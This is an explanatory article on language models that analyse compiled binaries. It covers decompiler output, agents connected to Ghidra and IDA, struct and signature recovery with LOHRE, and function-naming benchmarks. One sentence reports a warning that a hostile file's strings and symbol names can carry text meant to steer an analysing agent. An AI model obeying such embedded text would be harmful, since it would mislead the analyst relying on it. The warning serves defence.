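# Language models that read compiled programs: where their understanding of program behaviour fails

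## What a compiled program loses, and how a model reads what is left

Most software reaches its users as a *binary*, a compiled program made up of machine instructions and data, without its source code. Reverse engineers work out what binaries do, looking for malicious behaviour in unknown files, security flaws in products whose makers publish no source, and the rules of undocumented protocols. The work is slow and takes long training, and researchers have been trying to hand parts of it to language models. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, date one of the earliest experiments to 2022, when a team gave OpenAI's Codex model a "pop quiz" on code and found it promising on simple questions but unreliable. By July 2026 they counted 48 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. The models have improved a great deal since Codex.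 GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88% of the challenges in the benchmark SRE-Bench at the first attempt, according to OpenAI figures reported by Popular AI (2026) in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*.

Where models still go wrong depends a good deal on what the compiler threw away before they saw anything.

### One function in three forms

A short C function in an imaginary payment program receives an account and an amount. It rejects the payment if the balance is too low and otherwise deducts the amount from the balance.

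```c
struct account { int id; int balance; char name[16]; };

/* refuse payments the account cannot cover */
int withdraw(struct account *acc, int amount) {
    if (acc->balance < amount) {
        puts("insufficient funds");
        return -1;
    }
    acc->balance -= amount;
    return 0;
}
```

A compiler such as GCC, with optimisation on, turns this into about thirteen instructions for an Intel-type processor. *Disassembly* is those instructions written out as readable text, one at a time, with their addresses on the left:

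```
101180  mov   eax, [rdi+0x4]
101183  cmp   eax, esi
101185  jl    10118f
101187  sub   eax, esi
101189  mov   [rdi+0x4], eax
10118c  xor   eax, eax
10118e  ret
10118f  sub   rsp, 0x8
101193  lea   rdi, [102004]     ; "insufficient funds"
10119a  call  puts
10119f  mov   eax, 0xffffffff
1011a4  add   rsp, 0x8
1011a8  ret
```

The register `rdi` holds the address of the account, and `esi` holds the amount. The first line loads the balance, which is stored in the four bytes starting at offset 4 of the account. The next two lines compare the balance with the amount and jump to the refusal if the balance is smaller.

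A *decompiler* goes further and turns machine code into C-like text, called pseudocode. The two best-known are Ghidra, free software from the US National Security Agency, and Hex-Rays, part of the commercial package IDA Pro. For this function Ghidra's pseudocode would look roughly like this:

```c
undefined8 FUN_00101180(long param_1, int param_2) {
  int iVar1;
  iVar1 = *(int *)(param_1 + 4);
  if (iVar1 < param_2) {
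    puts("insufficient funds");
    return 0xffffffff;
  }
  *(int *)(param_1 + 4) = iVar1 - param_2;
  return 0;
}
```

| In the source | In the binary after compiling and stripping |
|---|---|
| The comparison and the subtraction | Remain, as instructions |
| The constant −1 | Remains, as the bit pattern 0xffffffff |
| The text "insufficient funds" | Remains, in a data area outside the instructions |
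| The call to the library function `puts` | Remains by name, because the system must find `puts` when the program starts |
| The names `withdraw`, `acc`, `amount`, `balance` | Disappear |
| The comment | Disappears |
| The type `struct account` | Disappears, except that something four bytes wide sits at position 4 |
| The boundary of the function | Remains here, but disappears if the compiler copies the code into a caller |

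The return type in the pseudocode is slightly wrong. The source returns a four-byte −1, which is 0xffffffff, but the pseudocode declares an eight-byte result, in which 0xffffffff is 4,294,967,295. Anyone who took the pseudocode literally and tested for a negative result would miss every refusal.

### Where the information goes

Compiling discards comments, local variable names and data layouts because machine code doesn't include them. The compiler normally keeps function names in a symbol table, and on request it adds debugging information that links instructions to source lines, variables and types. *Stripping* deletes both the symbol table and the debugging information. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes stripping as standard practice, partly because it makes the file smaller without changing how the program runs. In its example, the analysis tool replaces missing function names such as `deadlock_search`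 and `change_victim` with labels such as `sub_FFB80`, which it generates from addresses.

Optimisation obscures code in subtler ways. *Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026) shows the function `xmlFreeEntity` from the XML library LibXML2 beside Ghidra's pseudocode for a stripped build. Ghidra labels the function `FUN_0013a1f0`, one of about 2,300 functions in the binary. Two of the functions it calls keep their names because LibXML2 exports them for other programs to use. The compiler has split the code into two branches and copied one test into both. It has also put the address of `xmlFree` into a local variable, so most calls to `xmlFree` no longer show that name.

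The names that survive compilation can make a model look better than it is. For example, `xmlDictOwns` readily identifies LibXML2, whose source code is public. A model trained on that code could recall the function instead of analysing it. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it is a risk in any test on well-known open-source programs.

When a compiler inlines a small function, it copies the body into whichever function calls it, and the original can end up with no separate code in the binary. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) measures this in ExeBench, a large collection of C functions from GitHub that many decompilation studies use. Of its functions, 36.3% carry the modifiers `static` or `inline`, which permit the compiler to drop the separate copy, and 62% of those have no code of their own at GCC's aggressive optimisation setting `-O3`. These make up more than a fifth of the collection, though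 the share in complete programs may well differ because ExeBench takes functions out of their projects. A model therefore sometimes has no separate binary function to read for a given source function, and sometimes one binary function holds the code of several source functions. *REFORGE* (2026), a benchmark of function naming, adds that compilers also merge identical code, so at high optimisation it can be unclear which source declaration a binary function corresponds to.

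None of this is reversible in general, because many different source texts compile to the same instructions. *SoK* (2026) concludes that a decompiler should aim for readable code that does the same thing as the compiled program, since it cannot recover the original text deterministically.

### Visible gaps and invisible ones

A conventional decompiler works in stages, which Abusabha and Hwang (2026) describe in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*. It disassembles the code, translates it into an internal language that is the same for every processor, works out which blocks can follow which, tracks how values move between them, infers types, and arranges the result into loops and conditions. When a stage can't recover something, the decompiler puts a placeholder in the output. `undefined4` means four bytes of unknown type, `uVar1` is a variable whose name the tool had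 to make up, and a label beginning with `DAT_` stands for a piece of data at a fixed address. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, consider such placeholders a virtue because they show the reader what the analysis left open. Placeholders can also prevent the code from compiling. When the security researcher Edward Schwartz fed Ghidra's output to GCC, it stopped with the error "unknown type name 'undefined8'".

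A decompiler's output can be correct but hard to read. In an example from *SLaDe* (2023), Ghidra decompiles an optimised function correctly, but the result is long and closely follows the order of the instructions.

But placeholders do not mark every error, so the rest of the pseudocode may also be wrong. In the LibXML2 case, the source passes one argument to `xmlFreeNodeList` and the pseudocode passes none, with nothing to flag the loss. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023) shows a short networking function for which Ghidra mislabelled many of the variable types and missed a struct. In *Reverse engineering 101*, a programmer's blog post, Ghidra shows a 64-byte text buffer as 72 bytes because the compiler had added padding. The same pseudocode contains a check against memory corruption that the compiler had inserted.

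*LLM decompilers* are language models that write C from disassembly or rewrite a conventional decompiler's pseudocode into cleaner C. They remove the placeholders, but Liu and colleagues found that the models sometimes replace them with invented code.

A model's understanding also depends on which parts of the binary it receives. A number like 3.14 usually sits in a data area, outside the instructions that use it. *ReF Decompile* (2025) points out that earlier systems gave the model only cleaned-up instruction text, which left out such values and the addresses that jumps lead to, even though the binary still contained them. A model that can retrieve more of the binary has an advantage.

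### The agent's loop

An *agent* is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reads their output and decides what to do next. Suppose an analyst asks an agent where the payment program checks balances.

The agent starts by listing the functions, library calls and strings. Nearly all the functions have labels like `FUN_00101180`, so it looks for something readable and finds the string "insufficient funds". It looks up the one address that refers to this string and requests the pseudocode of the function there. The function compares a four-byte value, at position 4 in the memory its first parameter points to, with its second parameter, then subtracts the second parameter from that value. These look like a balance and a payment. The agent checks the callers for supporting evidence, such as one that copies a customer's name into position 8 of the same block of memory. It renames the function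 `withdraw`, defines a struct with a `balance` field at position 4, and applies the type. The decompiler then prints `acc->balance` instead of `*(int *)(param_1 + 4)` in every function where the agent applies the type. To test its guess, the agent can run the program in a debugger, or write a script that calls the function with a balance of 50 and an amount of 60 and checks that it returns −1.

Renaming makes the loop productive because each good name makes the callers easier to read. It also spreads early mistakes. If the agent had wrongly named the function `log_error`, every caller would then show a harmless-looking call to `log_error`, in the same type and colour as the names that survived compiling. The agent cannot tell its guesses from the original names unless it keeps a record outside the pseudocode.

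One practitioner's account matches this. In *LLM assisted reverse engineering*, ioma8 (2026), a hobbyist with two decades of experience, describes now mostly pointing an agent at the file, having it identify the platform and build, and telling it to document its findings as it goes. ioma8 finds that current models do fairly well on plain disassembly, without a decompiler. This is the impression of one person, who prefers a cheap DeepSeek model, but it suggests that pseudocode is less necessary than it was.

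### How models connect to Ghidra and IDA

*Ghidra MCP vs REA* (Aleinikov, 2026) splits the set-up into an engine, a bridge and an agent. The engine is the disassembler or decompiler. The bridge is normally a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. Ghidra has three bridges with confusingly similar names: GhidraMCP, ghidra-mcp and pyghidra-mcp. According to PyPI's *ghidraMCP* page, the first lets a model decompile code, rename functions and data, and list functions, classes, imports and exports. *pyghidra-mcp* opens a whole Ghidra project at once, so an agent can follow a call from one binary into another.

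IDA users long relied on a community server, IDA Pro MCP, but its author, mrexodia, now recommends the official one (*IDA Pro MCP*). According to Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib*, the official server works with Claude Code, Codex and any other agent that supports MCP, and can join an analyst's open session or run without a graphical interface. An agent can also work without an MCP server by writing its own Python scripts against IDA's programming interface. A third vendor, Binary Ninja (2026), added an MCP server to every edition of its version 6.0 in September, including the free one.

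It is hard to tell how many people work this way. Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), an open-source project that puts Ghidra, IDA, Hopper and other tools behind a single server, had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub when InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) covered it in October. Stars measure interest rather than daily use, though, and two commercial vendors now build and support such servers themselves, which is probably better evidence that the practice has become ordinary. Malware analysts at Cisco Talos have also taken it up, and their *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick* presents models connected to IDA Pro and Ghidra as a complement to the analyst rather than a replacement.

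The bridges differ in how much information they give the agent about the limits of an answer. Aleinikov compared them from their documentation and found that the Ghidra bridges mostly return what Ghidra shows and leave the agent to decide how far to trust it. REA is designed to return each result with evidence and an explicit statement of any gaps, and it does not treat an empty search as proof that something is absent. Aleinikov also warns that a hostile file is untrusted input for the model, because its strings and symbol names can contain text meant to steer the agent.

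### Four things that "understanding" can mean

A model might report that `FUN_00101180` "withdraws money from an account". Whether that counts as understanding depends on what the analyst needs, and researchers measure the different kinds of understanding separately.

One possibility is the *function signature*, which is the number, order and types of the parameters and the type of the result. Here the function takes a pointer to a struct and an integer, and returns a four-byte integer. The struct is a *user-defined type*, a layout declared by the programmer, and it is harder to recover than a plain integer because one function may access only one of its fields. Researchers can check answers against a build that still has its debugging information, but this takes some care because a decompiler can reinterpret how symbols relate to each other. *REBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for types and names,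 therefore takes its answers from the decompiler's reading of the debugging information.

A function's name or purpose is a less exact target. "Debit" and "charge_account" would both be good names for `withdraw`, but a score based on matching words would reject them. Strings in the program also help most with identifying purpose. The text "insufficient funds" is almost enough on its own, whatever the instructions around it do.

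A program's exact behaviour, or *program semantics*, is the outputs and side effects it produces for each input. A summary can describe a function's purpose correctly but omit, for example, whether it refuses a payment equal to the whole balance, and a security flaw may consist of exactly such a detail. Researchers test behaviour by having the model write C, then compiling and running it, with three increasingly strict measures. *Recompilability* is whether the code builds. *Re-executability* is whether the rebuilt code passes a fixed set of input and output tests. *Behavioural agreement* is whether it does the same as the original on inputs beyond those tests. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) gives a small example of code that meets only the first. A model rewrote IDA's pseudocode into clean C that compiled, but for the input 3 it returned the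 list 3, 7, 9, where the original returns 3, 5, 7. IDA's pseudocode was clumsier but still showed the key computation.

A good name does not imply correct behaviour, or vice versa. Ghidra's pseudocode for `withdraw` has the right comparison and subtraction, but it has no name, no struct and a doubtful return type.

Finally, a model can fail to understand how the whole program works: how functions share data, in what order they run, and whether a rebuilt version still does its job. Errors at this level can surface far from their cause. *PCodeTrans* (2026) describes a system that repairs decompiled code by comparing it with the original as both run. The paper includes a trace of `du`, the Unix tool that reports disk usage, in which the values in the original and rebuilt versions of one function first differ at line 50. The difference has no visible effect until line 59, where the rebuilt version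 passes its data to another function and crashes, while the original keeps running.

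## Recovering function signatures and data layouts: the LOHRE experiments

An analyst who wants to call a binary function from a script, or rewrite it in C, needs its signature. If a parameter points to a struct, the analyst also needs to know where each field is. A stripped binary contains neither, so a tool or a model has to infer both from how the instructions use registers and memory.

### Reading a signature from registers

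By convention, Linux programs for 64-bit Intel-type processors pass the first six integer or pointer arguments to a function in the registers `rdi`, `rsi`, `rdx`, `rcx`, `r8` and `r9`, in that order, and the function returns its result in `rax`. Windows uses a different order. Names such as `esi` and `eax` refer to the lower four bytes of the same registers. If a function reads one of the argument registers before writing to it, the value must have come from the caller, so it is almost certainly an argument.

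The number of bytes the code accesses helps narrow down a value's type. The `withdraw` function from the payment program reads only four bytes from `esi`, which fits an `int` and rules out a pointer. Its jump instruction, `jl`, treats the two numbers as signed; the compiler would have used `jb` for unsigned numbers. If callers read `eax` straight after the call, the function returns a value.

Calls to library functions help too, because their signatures are public. Trail of Bits' *Binary type inference in Ghidra* (2024) describes an extension that collects constraints from such calls and solves them together. Its example is a linked-list lookup that calls `memcmp`, which compares two blocks of memory. With the extension, Ghidra shows the list's node as a struct that points to another node of the same type, and no longer labels the search key's size as a pointer.

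A short function shows how much this kind of evidence leaves open.

```c
struct item { int limit; int left; void *owner; };

void attach(struct item *it, int flags, void *owner, int reserved) {
    it->owner = owner;
    it->left = it->limit - 1;
}
```

An optimising compiler might turn it into five instructions:

```
mov   eax, [rdi]
mov   [rdi+0x8], rdx
sub   eax, 0x1
mov   [rdi+0x4], eax
ret
```

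| In the source | What the instructions reveal |
|---|---|
| `struct item *it` | A pointer, because the code uses `rdi` as an address, to at least 16 bytes of memory |
| `int flags` | Probably some argument, because the code reads the third argument register and a second must come before it. Its type is unknown |
| `void *owner` | An eight-byte value, which could be a pointer or a 64-bit integer, because the code only copies it |
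| `int reserved` | Nothing, because no instruction reads `ecx` |
| `void` result | `eax` holds `limit - 1` at the end, so the function might return an integer |

The rest of the program can settle some of this. Another function may use the value at position 8 as an address, which makes it a pointer. If a caller sets `ecx` just before the call, the function may take a fourth argument, though the value could also be left over from the caller's own work. If no caller reads `eax`, the function either returns nothing or returns a value that every caller ignores, and no further analysis can determine which. Bosamiya, Woo and Parno start from this limit in *TRex*, arguing that a tool cannot recover lost source types in general and should instead reconstruct types that fit what the code does.

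### From rules to language models

The first systems applied these clues through hand-written rules. TypeArmor (2016) protected programs against hijacked calls by letting a call through a pointer reach only functions whose signature fits the call. To infer signatures, it worked out which registers each function reads before writing to them. A signature error can block a legitimate call or let a hijacked one through. Other systems, starting with TIE in 2011, turned each instruction into a constraint and solved for types that satisfied all of them. *From Heuristics to Transformers*, a survey by Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), notes that this approach is weak when a program hardly uses a variable, because there are too few constraints and the solver falls back on a generic type.

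Neural networks replaced the rules with patterns learned from examples. EKLAVYA (2017) trained separate networks to predict the number of parameters a function takes and the type of each. *Nimbus* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2022) merged these into one network, which needed only the first 40 instructions of a function because compiled code usually reads its arguments near the start. It got the number of parameters right for 97.25% of functions, and the type of each of the first three parameters right for 96 to 98%. Its accuracy on return types was only 76%, even with the last 40 instructions, where the evidence for them is concentrated.

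The high scores need some qualification because Nimbus chose among only twelve labels. One was "pointer to a struct", so it could be right without identifying any of the struct's fields. Qian and colleagues also don't describe keeping whole projects out of the training data, and accuracy in this task depends heavily on whether the code is familiar. *Practical Type Inference* (Seidel, Thomas and Rieck, 2026) presents XTRIDE, which compares the code around each variable with a database of known examples. It predicted 98.26% of variable types correctly in functions that also occurred in its training data, but 68.66% in functions that did not. Its best precision for signatures in unfamiliar firmware was 61.27%.

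*TYGR* (2024) instead applied a neural network to a graph of how values flow through the function. A graph suits structs better than a plain sequence of instructions because each field access forms its own branch. Language models then removed the need to choose from a fixed set of answers. ReSym (2024), which combines fine-tuned language models with conventional program analysis, can generate field names and types that no database contains. On macOS, where programs written in Objective-C keep their method names, Kharlamova, Sun and Yu (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Interfaces*, gave a language model analysis tools and a checker that rejects malformed signatures and returns the errors to the model. The share of method signatures recovered rose from 15% with conventional tools to 86%. Much of this recovery depends on the method names. For example, a method called `initWithCoder:` usually takes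 an `NSCoder` object, and a model trained on enough Apple code can infer the type from the name.

The newer methods do not always outperform the older ones. *TRex*, which uses deduction and no machine learning, scored 0.35 on the Coreutils programs and 0.40 on the SPEC CPU programs, according to its conference slides, while ReSym scored 0.27 and 0.23. The scores combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. They cover all kinds of types, and the results for structs alone are very different.

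### The hash table that became a tree

Most functions use only some of a struct's fields, as `withdraw` uses only the balance. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026), in *Idioms*, call this the scattered evidence problem. They also found that earlier benchmarks had mostly hidden it. Only 1.9% of the functions in the ExeBench test set they used involve a struct or a union (a type whose fields share the same memory). In RealType, the dataset they built from C projects on GitHub, 53.4% do, and the average user-defined type has 17.6 fields, including those in nested structs.

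Their system, also called Idioms, is a fine-tuned language model that rewrites a decompiler's pseudocode as C and adds the struct definitions. It also reads neighbouring functions to gather scattered evidence, starting with the target function's callers and callees, then their neighbours in turn. It exactly recovered 13.3% of the structs among the parameters of unoptimised RealType functions, while TRex recovered 1.7%.

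The hash table that Dramko and colleagues use as an example shows why context matters. A hash table stores items in numbered slots and computes an item's slot from its contents. The source defines two structs. The main one, `hash`, has five fields:

| Position | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `hash_size` | The number of slots, a four-byte integer |
| 4 | `item_cnt` | The number of items stored, a four-byte integer |
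| 8 | `data` | A pointer to the second struct |
| 16 | `hash_make_key` | A pointer to the function that computes an item's slot |
| 24 | `cmp_item` | A pointer to the function that compares two items |

The second struct, `gap_array`, consists of a length and a pointer to the array that holds the items.

The function `hash_find_index` searches the table for an item and returns its slot number. Given this function alone, a version of Idioms produced a hash table whose slots hold linked lists, a common design but not the one in the source. It therefore misread the returned slot number as a hash value. Dramko and colleagues point out that the function's pseudocode is consistent with both designs. When it was also given the neighbouring functions, Idioms got both structs right.

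Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LOHRE*, gave Idioms a slightly different version of the same function, and this time its output described a tree. It named the function `tree_find`, the table's size `root` and the hashing function `compare`, and it added a node struct with `parent`, `left` and `right` fields that nothing in the program supports. The addresses in this version are typical of a Windows library, and Idioms had no Windows programs in its training data, which may partly explain the error.

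The tree puts every field that the function uses at the correct position, so the C code still reads the right bytes, but the meaning of the fields and the contents of the memory they point to are wrong. A careful reader could notice that the code compares a loop counter with `root`, which makes sense for a size but not for the root of a tree. An analyst skimming the output, or an agent that copies these names into the rest of the program, could easily miss the error.

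ReSym made nearly the opposite mistake on the same example, recognising a hash table but leaving out the `data` field. Read as ordinary C, its definition puts a function pointer at position 8, where the program stores the pointer to its data, and also places the comparison function eight bytes too early. Seidel and colleagues warn that such errors compound, because a decompiler applies the wrong positions in every function that receives the struct.

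### What a wrong layout does to a fuzzer

A *fuzzer* tests a program by running it on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. If a function takes a struct, a fuzzer given the layout can fill each field with a sensible value. If a model places the account balance in the payment program at position 0 instead of position 4, the fuzzer writes 1,000 at position 0 and leaves position 4 at zero. `withdraw` then reads a balance of zero and rejects any positive amount. The fuzzer can try a million such payments without reaching the subtraction, so finding no flaws there would be very little evidence that the subtraction is correct.

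Functions often begin with checks of this kind on sizes, version numbers or null pointers, so an input with the wrong layout tends to fail within the first few instructions. Such an input can also crash the program, as ReSym's version of the hash table probably would, because the program would follow a function pointer as if it pointed to the stored items. The malformed input would be to blame, but someone would still have to investigate the crash.

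LOHRE uses the same effect as evidence. If inputs built from one layout get further into the function than inputs built from another, the first layout is more likely to be right.

### How LOHRE tests a guess

LOHRE needs no special training. It divides the work among four agents, all running on the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents use Ghidra to read code and an emulator called Qiling to run it. An emulator imitates the processor and operating system in software, so LOHRE can run a single function on chosen inputs without running the whole program.

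The model first reads the pseudocode, proposes a signature and struct layouts, and gives each field an initial confidence score of at most 0.5. LOHRE then picks the field with the lowest score and builds two inputs. One follows the current guess, and the other differs only in giving that field a different type of the same width, such as a 64-bit integer in place of a pointer. The emulator runs the function once on each input, from the same starting conditions, and stops a run after 100,000 instructions or five seconds. The model uses the results to revise the layout and the score, and the cycle repeats until every relevant field reaches 0.9 or the function has gone through 20 rounds. The scores are the model's own assessments of the evidence, whereas XTRIDE calibrates its scores on examples with known answers.

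For the hash table, the type of the field at position 8 was still uncertain after the first reading. The field was eight bytes wide, and the function only passed it to a helper, much as `attach` only copies `owner`. LOHRE tested two possibilities. In one run it made the field a pointer to a small struct containing a length and an array. The helper read both and returned an item, and the search finished successfully. In the other run it made the field a plain number, which the helper used as an address, and the run stopped with an invalid memory read. LOHRE therefore typed the field as a pointer to a nested struct, and so recovered both structs from the source.

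A full record of even a short run can contain thousands of instructions, so LOHRE gives the model a summary instead. Its first part is a measure of how far the run got:

*d* = *B* + *N*

Here *B* is the number of different basic blocks (stretches of code with no jumps inside them) that the run entered, and *N* is the number of calls to functions outside the binary. If *d* is higher for the altered input than for the original, the altered type is tentatively preferred. The second part lists what the program did with the field's value, such as whether it used the value as an address, compared it, or passed it to a library function as an argument of known type. This is essential because a run can get further for reasons unrelated to the field. It also helps when both runs get equally far, as they would in `attach`, where a pointer and an integer are equally easy to copy.

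LOHRE stores what it learns about a struct in a knowledge base for that binary. When another function appears to use the same struct, LOHRE compares field positions and types, merges compatible versions, and keeps the confidence scores so that later tests can concentrate on the doubtful fields. It provisionally treats bytes that no function has used so far as padding, which a later function may replace with fields. If a later run contradicts an inherited field, LOHRE lowers the field's score and tests it again. The knowledge base can also connect functions that share a struct but never call each other, which Idioms can miss because it collects context along the call graph.

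### Results

Jiang and colleagues tested LOHRE on RealType, which they compiled at four optimisation levels, and on 4,280 functions from 33 components of Windows 11. These components offer services through remote procedure calls (RPC), which let one program run a function inside another. One RPC function may create an object that several others later use, so the evidence for the object's layout is spread across functions with no direct connection.

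The main measure is structural accuracy. A struct counts as correct only if its total size is right and every field has the right position, width and type, including the fields of any structs nested inside it. Names don't matter, and there is no partial credit. A related measure, nominal accuracy, also requires every field name to match the source exactly.

| Structural accuracy (%) | RealType, average of four levels | Windows RPC |
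|---|---|---|
| LOHRE | 57.85 | 35.6 |
| LOHRE without execution | 19.28 | 9.2 |
| LOHRE without the knowledge base | 41.03 | 10.0 |
| LOHRE with full execution records | 30.33 | 14.3 |
| ReSym | 23.40 | 13.3 |
| Idioms | 13.85 | 2.2 |

LOHRE recovered 57.85% of the structs in RealType and 35.6% of those in the Windows components. Without execution, these figures fell to 19.28% and 9.2%, below ReSym's on both datasets. Most of LOHRE's advantage therefore came from running the function and observing the result, and the general-purpose model was not especially good at guessing layouts from code alone.

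Removing the knowledge base reduced accuracy to 41.03% on RealType and 10.0% on Windows RPC. The relative loss was much larger on Windows, as one would expect if the evidence there is scattered across unconnected functions. Replacing the summary with full execution records reduced accuracy on RealType to 30.33%, although the records contained more information. Jiang and colleagues attribute this drop to models' difficulty in reasoning over very long inputs.

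These internal comparisons are stronger evidence than the comparison with Idioms, since the model and the scoring stay the same. The Idioms scores match, to the decimal, those that Dramko and colleagues had already published for RealType, so Jiang and colleagues may have carried them over, in which case the scoring may differ. Dramko and colleagues count a variable as wrong whenever they can't match it to one in the source, which can make a system look worse than it is. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because Idioms did no better on structs when scored only on function parameters, which are easy to match.

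LOHRE recovered names much less accurately than layouts, with a nominal accuracy of 16.70% on RealType and 11.5% on Windows RPC. These scores are low partly because they count only exact matches, which would reject `capacity` where the source has `hash_size`.

Compiler optimisation made surprisingly little difference. LOHRE's structural accuracy fell from 60.6% with no optimisation to 56.1% at `-O3`, and ReSym and Idioms also lost only a few points. However, the RealType builds disabled inlining at every optimisation level. Dramko and colleagues had done the same, because a function that contains the code of several others has no single correct source to score against. They expect inlining might help by bringing scattered evidence together, but couldn't test this. The `-O3` result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary optimised software, where inlining is common.

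LOHRE is also slow. It averaged 401 seconds and 142,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per function, compared with 1.9 seconds and 1,500 tokens for Idioms. At DeepSeek's list prices, LOHRE costs about three cents per function. Processing a library the size of LibXML2, which has roughly 2,300 functions, would cost around $70 and take nearly eleven days if LOHRE handled one function at a time. This seems practical for a few dozen functions that an analyst cares about, but less so for routine scanning of many files.

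Jiang and colleagues tested whether a capable agent with the same tools could work out such a procedure for itself, using the `-O3` build of RealType. A general agent using the same DeepSeek model reached 21.6%, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 40.1%, against 56.1% for LOHRE. Both agents used more than four times as many tokens as LOHRE. With the model held constant, the procedure more than doubled accuracy. The Claude result suggests that a better model can make up part of the difference, although the two agents also differed in other ways. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than either of these, so LOHRE's lead over a general agent may well be smaller today. LOHRE might also do better with a stronger model, but the experiments didn't cover either case.

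### What execution cannot settle

The emulator could run 83.8% of the RealType cases. The others failed for reasons such as missing libraries, so LOHRE fell back on reading the code. The published scores include these cases, which lowers the averages.

Getting further into a function is an imperfect sign of a correct layout. An altered input with the correct type got further than the original in 82.4% of RealType cases. An altered input with a wrong type stopped earlier in 62.2% of cases and made no difference in 28.0%. It got further in the remaining 9.7%, usually because it triggered a long error-handling routine. Jiang and colleagues report that LOHRE corrected these mistakes within 1.61 further rounds on average, with the help of the list of uses.

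Fields that no function accesses are a harder limit. If they lie between fields that the program uses, LOHRE can detect the gap but not identify what fills it. If they lie at the end of the struct, LOHRE may have no evidence that they exist, in which case it gets the total size wrong and the whole struct counts as a failure. That scoring is debatable, since *REBENCH* scores models only on what is visible in the decompiled code, on the grounds that no reverse engineer could do better. But the missing bytes can still matter to a fuzzer if another part of the program copies the whole struct.

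DeepSeek's model may have memorized some of the answers. RealType comes from public GitHub projects, some of which may have been in the model's training data, and Microsoft publishes the specifications of many Windows RPC services. Memorization could have raised all the LOHRE scores, but it can't explain why accuracy collapsed when Jiang and colleagues removed execution or the knowledge base, since what the model had memorized stayed the same. On Windows, memorization can also cause errors, because Microsoft changes internal structs between releases and the model may have memorized an old version.

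The signatures have gaps as well. LOHRE may leave out unused parameters, such as `reserved` in `attach`. It also infers the meaning of the return value from a single path through the function. For `withdraw`, a run with a sufficient balance returns 0. A report based only on this run would not mention that the function can also return −1, and anyone who wrote a program from it would have no reason to check whether a payment had gone through. Ten reverse engineers of varying experience rated ten of LOHRE's reports from 1 to 10, and the average scores were between 7.2 and 9.2 for everything except the return value, which scored lower.

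## Inferring what a function is for: benchmarks of function naming

A signature shows how to call a function but not what the function is for. An analyst facing thousands of labels like `FUN_00101180` mostly wants to know which few functions deserve a closer look, and good names are the quickest guide. Researchers also like names because they don't have to produce the right answers themselves. They can compile open-source code, strip the names from the binary, ask a model to name each function, and compare its guesses with the programmers' own names.

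This tests understanding only if programmers name functions after what they do. Artuso, Di Luna and colleagues (2019) call this the "sensible programmer" assumption in *In Nomine Function*, and think it usually holds, especially in large professional projects. But several names can suit the same function, and a benchmark records only one. In the payment program, for example, `debit` would also suit the function named `withdraw`. Even a perfect name is too short to describe most of what a function does. In Artuso and colleagues' collection of nearly nine million functions from Ubuntu packages, names averaged 2.7 words after they had removed library prefixes and other words that reveal nothing about purpose.

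### What a model has to go on

Functions like `withdraw` are the easiest to name because they contain text or call library functions whose names survive in the compiled program. Without such clues, a model has to rely on constants and the pattern of the computation.

*RECOPILOT* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example, an encryption function that IDA labels `sub_1909`. Its pseudocode contains no strings or library calls. The function works through a buffer in 16-byte blocks, combines each block with the previous result, and passes it to another function. It then stores the last block at position 176 of a struct. AES uses 16-byte blocks, and its 128-bit version needs eleven 16-byte round keys, which take up exactly 176 bytes. Combining each block with the previous result is a standard mode called cipher block chaining (CBC). A model that has learned these facts can get close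 to the source name, `AES_CBC_encrypt_buffer`. Reading the function that `sub_1909` calls, which encrypts a single block, would confirm the guess.

A function's callers and callees are often the best remaining evidence of what it is for. Abusabha and Hwang describe how earlier systems came to use them. AsmDepictor translated a function's own instructions into a name, while SymLM also used its callers and callees.

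### One guess, several scores

Suppose the original name is `mat_multiply` and a model answers `matrix_multiplication`. *Exact match* gives this no credit. Neither does *token F1*, which splits both names into words and counts the ones they share. If *P* is the fraction of the guessed words that appear in the original, and *R* is the fraction of the original words that appear in the guess, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

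Here both fractions are zero. *Embedding similarity* uses a language model to turn each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. By this measure, the two names are close.

| Guess for `mat_multiply` | Exact match | Token F1 | Embedding similarity | Right about behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `MatMultiply` | 1, ignoring case and underscores | 1 | Very high | Yes |
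| `matrix_multiplication` | 0 | 0 | High | Yes |
| `mat_add` | 0 | 0.5 | Probably high | No |

`mat_add` is plausible but wrong, and token F1 prefers it to a correct synonym.

*REBENCH* uses a dictionary of programming synonyms instead. In its example, the original name is `extract_trim_name` and the guess is `get_file_name`. The two share one word out of three, for a token F1 of 0.33. The dictionary lists "get" as a synonym for "extract", which raises the score to 0.8. That is generous, because the calculation doesn't count the wrong word "file" against the guess. Counting it would give 0.67.

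Such choices, along with differences in the test data, make scores from different papers very hard to compare. According to *REBENCH*, AsmDepictor scored 0.715 on its own test set and 0.05 in a later comparison.

### Which functions a benchmark can score

Scoring a guessed function name requires matching the binary function to the source function it came from. In *REFORGE*, published in July 2026, Nicolas Koller and Andreas Schmidt argue that this matching is a bigger obstacle to fair testing than the models themselves, and that most benchmarks don't report how well it worked.

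REFORGE uses 15 small C programs, written for the study, that contain 226 functions. It compiles them at four optimisation levels, both with debugging information and stripped. The debugging information gives each function's name, its addresses, and the source file and line where it is declared. A separate parser lists the functions in the source, and REFORGE joins the two lists by file and line. It then looks for the same addresses in Ghidra's analysis of the stripped build, which is the version given to the model. A match counts as high-confidence only if it passes eight checks. For example, the source must contain only one candidate, the address ranges must overlap by at least 95%, and Ghidra must not have reported a serious problem.

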